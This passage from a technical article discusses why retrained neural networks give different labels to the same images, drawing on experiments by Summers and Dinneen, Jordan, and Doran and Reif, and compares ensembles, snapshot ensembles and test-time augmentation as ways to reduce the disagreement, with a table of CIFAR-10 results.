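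If "the output" means the network's accuracy, Doran and Reif were nearly right. Jordan's results suggest that order has very little effect on how accurate a fully trained network is on new images of the same kind. Doran and Reif would be wrong only if "the output" meant the network's answer to each image, which is the meaning that matters when the outputs of two networks go to a voter.

The ease of the task would also have kept the number of changed labels low. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, the disagreement rate was about 19 times as high on the photographs of CIFAR-10 as on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The same test on photographs might have changed about a thousand labels, though comparing accuracy alone still might not have revealed the changes.

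The description of *BNN PYNQ* gives no seed or shuffling settings. ykshr (2017), in *[BNN-PYNQ] Training script for cucumber9*, published an adaptation of one of the package's training scripts for a different set of images. The adapted script sets the seed to 1234, with the comment "for reproducibility?", and sets an option called "shuffle_parts" to 1. The option's name suggests that the program shuffles the whole training set as a single block.

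If Doran and Reif used similar settings, the program would have reshuffled the images from the file. The experiment would then have compared two random orders and would not have tested an extreme order, such as all the 0s followed by all the 1s.

The fixed seed can't explain why the output stayed the same, because rearranging the file still changes the order in which the network receives the images. The seed probably kept the starting weights the same, but the one-bit experiment shows that this does little to keep the output the same once anything else changes. The program also couldn't have restored the old order by sorting file names, since all the images were in one file.

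These settings come from someone else's adaptation, and Doran and Reif may have used different ones. In their acknowledgements, they credit a large part of the experimental work to a student thesis by Colin Dreher and Alexander Lau, *Reliability of Machine Learning*, which might contain the missing details. Without those details, someone making a safety argument could cite the result as a sign that accuracy on MNIST is stable under reordering, but not as evidence that retraining reproduces the same classifier.

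### What reduces the spread

The most effective way to reduce disagreement between networks is to train several and average their outputs (an ensemble). Averaging cancels some of each network's peculiarities, so two ensembles agree more often than two single networks do.

Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one, so Summers and Dinneen also tried two methods that take less computation. A snapshot ensemble comes from a single training run. Every 100 epochs, the program lowers the step size to zero, saves a copy of the network, and raises the step size again, producing five copies over 500 epochs. Test-time augmentation averages one network's outputs over several versions of each image, such as a mirror image or slightly shifted crops. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 when every source of randomness varied.

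| Method | Training runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| Average of 2 networks | 2 | 0.19 | 6.9% |
| Average of 5 networks | 5 | 0.12 | 4.1% |
| Average of 20 networks | 20 | 0.11 | 2.0% |
| Snapshot ensemble | 1 | 0.19 | 6.1% |
| Mirror images and 81 crops | 1 | 0.19 | 6.9% |
| Snapshot ensemble with mirror images and 81 crops | 1 | 0.16 | 4.6% |

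The methods that save training time slow down inference. With 81 crops and their mirror images, the network processes 162 versions of each picture. Combining this with five snapshots takes 810 evaluations. At the 328 microseconds that CNV W1A1 takes per image, one label would take more than a quarter of a second, which is too slow for many safety functions.

The results on MNIST were less encouraging. Averaging over small shifts of the image reduced the disagreement rate from 0.56% to 0.38%, but snapshot ensembles only reduced it to 0.55%. Mirror images don't help here, because a mirrored digit usually isn't a digit. A remedy that works on one task may not work on another.

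When Summers and Dinneen made every layer of their CIFAR-10 network eight times as wide, the disagreement rate fell from 10.7% to 3.8%. The wider networks were also more accurate, so it isn't clear whether the width itself was responsible. Augmenting the training images also seems to reduce variation between runs. Jordan compared networks trained without augmentation to networks trained with it on only a fifth of the data. Both groups were about 87.5% accurate, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation.

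Summers and Dinneen also tried different training lengths and optimization methods, limits on the size of the gradient, and averaging the gradient over nearby weights. None of these made the networks noticeably more alike without reducing their accuracy.

It is not yet clear whether ensembles would also narrow the spread in certified robustness. Le and Cao verified only single networks, and verifying five at once would require more computation.

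No remedy makes retrained networks identical. Two ensembles of 20 networks still gave different labels to about 200 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, because some images will have almost equal scores for two classes however many networks are averaged. Engineers who need the same network again have to repeat the original training run exactly, including its data order, or save the weights.
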